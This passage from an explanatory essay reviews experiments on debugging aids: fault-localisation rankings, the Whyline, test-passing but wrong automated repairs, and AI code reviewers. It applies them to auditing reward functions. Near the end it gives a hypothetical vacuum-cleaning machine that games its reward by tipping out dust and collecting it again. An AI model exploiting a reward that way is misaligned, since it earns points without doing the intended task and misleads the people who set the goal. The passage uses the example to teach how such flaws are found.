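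The other ten students used the tool for both faults. For half of them, the researchers moved the faulty lines to different places on the lists.

| | Original position | Average time | Changed position | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 7th | 10:12 | 35th | 12:36 |
| NanoXML | 83rd | 15:12 | 16th | 18:30 |

Students took longer with the changed list for both Tetris and NanoXML, even though the faulty NanoXML line had moved up. Neither difference was significant, but the groups were so small that a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Four students with the changed Tetris list compensated for the change by opening another line, third on the list, in the same function as the fault.

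### Seeing the faulty line

Researchers had usually judged these tools by how high they ranked the faulty line. This assumes that programmers will recognise a fault as soon as they see the line that contains it, which Parnin and Orso call "perfect bug understanding". They tested this using logs of students' clicks. Of the ten students who opened the faulty line from the list, only one then stopped using the tool, while the other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Some may have been checking an idea they already had, but the result is hard to reconcile with instant recognition. Kaur and colleagues similarly found that data scientists could see a defect in a chart and accept it.

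The students skipped lines in the list, changed direction about ten times each, and often searched for a line that matched a guess they had already made. Several said they gave up on the tool for NanoXML because it flagged too many irrelevant lines.

The tool may have improved the quality of the repairs. Quite a few students without it changed the rotation code so that square blocks stayed put, but didn't correct the number of orientations, which was the underlying error. Nobody who used the tool did this. Someone repairing a reward can make the same mistake by penalizing one bad behaviour without fixing its cause.

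### The dispute over whether these tools help

Two larger experiments reached opposite conclusions. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis*, found that fault localisation tended not to make debugging more efficient and might slightly weaken people's ability to detect faults. Participants usually just skimmed the lines the tool flagged. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) replied with *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, in which professionals did much better with such a tool.

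| | Parnin and Orso | Xie and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 graduate students | 207 undergraduates | 36 professionals |
| Faults | 2 | 17 tasks with planted faults | 16 real faults |
| Lines in each program | 2,403 and 4,408 | 17 to 500 | 22,000 to 96,000 |
| Source of the ranking | A real tool, partly altered | A real tool | Simulated, with the fault always in the top ten |

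Xia and colleagues divided the professionals into three groups of 12 and gave each person four faults to debug. One group got lists that always had the faulty line in the first five places, another got lists that had it in sixth to tenth place, and the third got no list. The times below exclude failed attempts.

| | Fault in the top five | Fault in sixth to tenth place | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
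| Faults repaired | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| Average time | 11 minutes | 16 minutes | 26 minutes |

These differences are large, but the statistical tests probably overstate their certainty, because they appear to treat each person's four repairs as independent. More importantly, the simulated tools never missed a fault. The experiment therefore shows the value of a reliable tool, but not what happens when people trust one that fails, as they did with the spreadsheet tool.

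The reliability of the rankings may explain much of the difference between Xia and colleagues' results and Parnin and Orso's. Among Xia and colleagues' participants who had a list, 75% read the first five lines in order, but only 33% read the first six in order. If Parnin and Orso's students behaved similarly, moving a line from 83rd to 16th place would have made little difference, because few would have reached either position.

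Program size probably matters too. One of the 16 faults was in a mathematics library, where the code divided a whole number by two and the programming language rounded the result down. The fix was to replace `dim / 2` with `0.5 * dim`. All three people with the more accurate list fixed it, in 7 to 16 minutes, and all three without a list failed. One of those who failed had correctly suspected a loss of precision but couldn't tell which of the many calculations caused it. In a 50-line program, that person could have checked every calculation.

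In a small program, the faulty line is already in view, so the problem is instead to work out what is wrong with it. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) gave 20 developers three faulty web programs of about 40 lines each. For some tasks, the developers received two possible locations of the fault, and for others, two possible explanations with steps for testing each. In each pair, one was right and one was wrong. The locations didn't significantly help, but the explanations made developers six times more likely to succeed.

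The correct explanations came from published answers to the same problems, so it would be hard for a real tool to match them. But developers did need help explaining the bugs. Only 39% of their own explanations were correct, and those who had a correct explanation before they could run the code were five times more likely to succeed.

A short readable reward is more like these small programs than like a mathematics library. Its reader can see every term, so a tool that points to one may add little, but a suggestion such as "check whether the machine can earn the same points twice" might help a lot. Finding the right item is a larger part of the work when a rubric has hundreds of items.

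Program size doesn't perfectly predict whether a debugging aid will help, though. Parnin and Orso describe two older experiments by Weiser and Lyle on slicing, a method that shows only the lines that can affect a chosen value. Slicing didn't help programmers with a 100-line program, but a later version, printed on paper, helped programmers find some faults faster in a 25-line program.

### Asking why something happened

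Amy Ko and Brad Myers built the Whyline, a debugging tool that starts from a visible symptom instead of a list of lines. Their 2009 paper, *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, illustrates it with a painting program that draws in the wrong colour. The Whyline records the program as it runs. The user clicks on a stroke and selects a question about why it has that colour, and the tool shows the step that set it. A follow-up question leads to the line responsible, where the program used the green slider's value for the blue part of the colour.

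In a test of the Whyline, 20 master's students worked on two real faults in a 150,000-line program. Half used the Whyline and half used an ordinary debugger with the same screen layout. Each student had 30 minutes per fault to find the cause and recommend a change.

| Task | Succeeded with the Whyline | Succeeded with the debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that does nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
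| Find out why a list omits a name | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Whyline users also finished the checkbox task about twice as fast. The evidence from the harder task is weaker than reported, because an exact test of 4 successes against 0 gives a p-value of about 0.09. The comparison may also overstate the Whyline's advantage, since neither group could edit the program, and programmers often debug by changing something to see what happens.

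The Whyline can also answer questions about why something did not happen, but participants hardly ever asked them. The answers were slow to compute, so it is unclear whether they found the questions unhelpful or just didn't want to wait.

Ko and Myers conclude that the tool helps people find the faulty part of a program but often doesn't help them understand the fault, because it has no information about what the program is meant to do. Reward bars have the same limit.

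### Repairs that pass every test

Some tools also suggest a repair. They try many small changes to the code until every test passes, but a repair that passes every test can still be wrong. Suppose the only test that includes bumps has exactly one. Changing `reward += 5 * bumps` to `reward -= 5` would pass, but the machine would lose no additional reward for a second bump.

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) tested the effect of such suggestions in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* They recruited 40 computer science students with a median of six years of programming experience. Each student worked on four real faults: one with no suggestion, two with a correct suggestion written by a person or a tool, and one with a tool's suggestion that passed every test but was wrong. The researchers didn't say which suggestions were correct, but they warned everyone that a fault can remain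 even when all the tests pass.

| Result | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | 38% | 20% | 93% |
| Repair that passed the tests but was wrong | 15% | 68% | 4% |
| Repair that failed a test | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| No repair | 38% | 8% | 1% |

Wrong suggestions greatly increased the number of faulty repairs that passed the tests (p < 0.0001). This is the worst outcome in practice, because nothing alerts anyone to the remaining fault. Correct repairs fell from 38% to 20%, but this drop was only weakly significant.

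Participants had some sense that the tools' wrong suggestions were worse, rating them 6.1 out of 10 for quality on average, compared with 8.8 for the correct ones. One wrote that a suggestion seemed to treat the symptoms and not the disease. But most still submitted a faulty repair, and more experienced programmers were no better at avoiding this. After wrong suggestions, 75% of participants' explanations showed no real understanding of the fault, compared with 30% after correct ones.

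They nevertheless liked the suggestions. On average, they rated their likelihood of using such a tool at 9 out of 10, although one in three of the suggestions they had seen was wrong.

Offering several suggestions may not solve the problem. Eladawy and colleagues describe an experiment by Cambronero and others in which all participants knew which line was faulty, and half also saw five possible repairs. All five repairs passed the tests, but only one was correct. The participants who saw the repairs were neither more accurate nor faster than those who did not.

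A repaired reward can likewise agree with every human ranking collected so far and still be flawed.

### AI reviewers

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the program. Code review is more like reward auditing than debugging is, because reviewers don't know whether they will find a fault. Language models now write many reviews, and companies have to decide how people should use them.

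The most relevant result comes from a controlled study of expert developers, summarised in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). Developers who received AI-written reviews found more low-severity problems but no additional high-severity ones. The reviews changed which parts of the code they looked at, but didn't save them time or make them more confident. An AI review could therefore make an audit look more productive by lengthening its list of problems, without making it more likely to catch a dangerous flaw.

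AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that language models often judge that correct code fails its requirements. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight expert developers commented on AI reviews of ten pieces of the company's code and called some reviews irrelevant or completely incorrect. Neither result shows how often a person would accept a false alarm and change correct code.

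Developers tend to see these tools as useful. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), 69% of those surveyed thought an AI reviewer had slightly improved their code. But people wrote about as many review comments as before, and the researchers found no conclusive evidence that the tool saved time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* also cites industrial data on 4,335 proposed changes. Developers acted on many of the AI's comments but complained of faulty and unnecessary ones, and changes took longer to close on average.

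In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two designs of an AI code review tool. One showed the AI's review at the start, and the other let developers ask the AI questions when they wanted to. They generally preferred to see the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. We can't infer from their preference which design helps people find more faults, since people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment tended to do better with designs they liked less.

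### Looking for a fault without a failing test

In all the debugging experiments, participants had a failing test or another visible symptom, so they knew a fault existed and could check whether a repair removed the symptom. Someone who audits a reward often has no symptom to start from. None of the experiments included a correct program, so they can't show how often the tools would lead people to "repair" code that had no fault.

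An auditor can sometimes create a failing test by comparing returns, as Knox and colleagues did with a crash and a parked car. But a ranking of suspicious lines could still mislead. Suppose every sign and weight in the vacuum cleaner's code is correct, so all four tests pass. The auditor adds a fifth test, which fails if a machine that tips out its bin and collects the dust again outscores one that cleans once without bumping into anything. The test fails because the first machine earns 75 points and the second 37.

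Tarantula would then give the highest suspicion score, 0.57, to the penalty for running time. That penalty is correct, and it is the only line that reduces the reward from the trick. The flaw is that no line deducts points for putting dust back.
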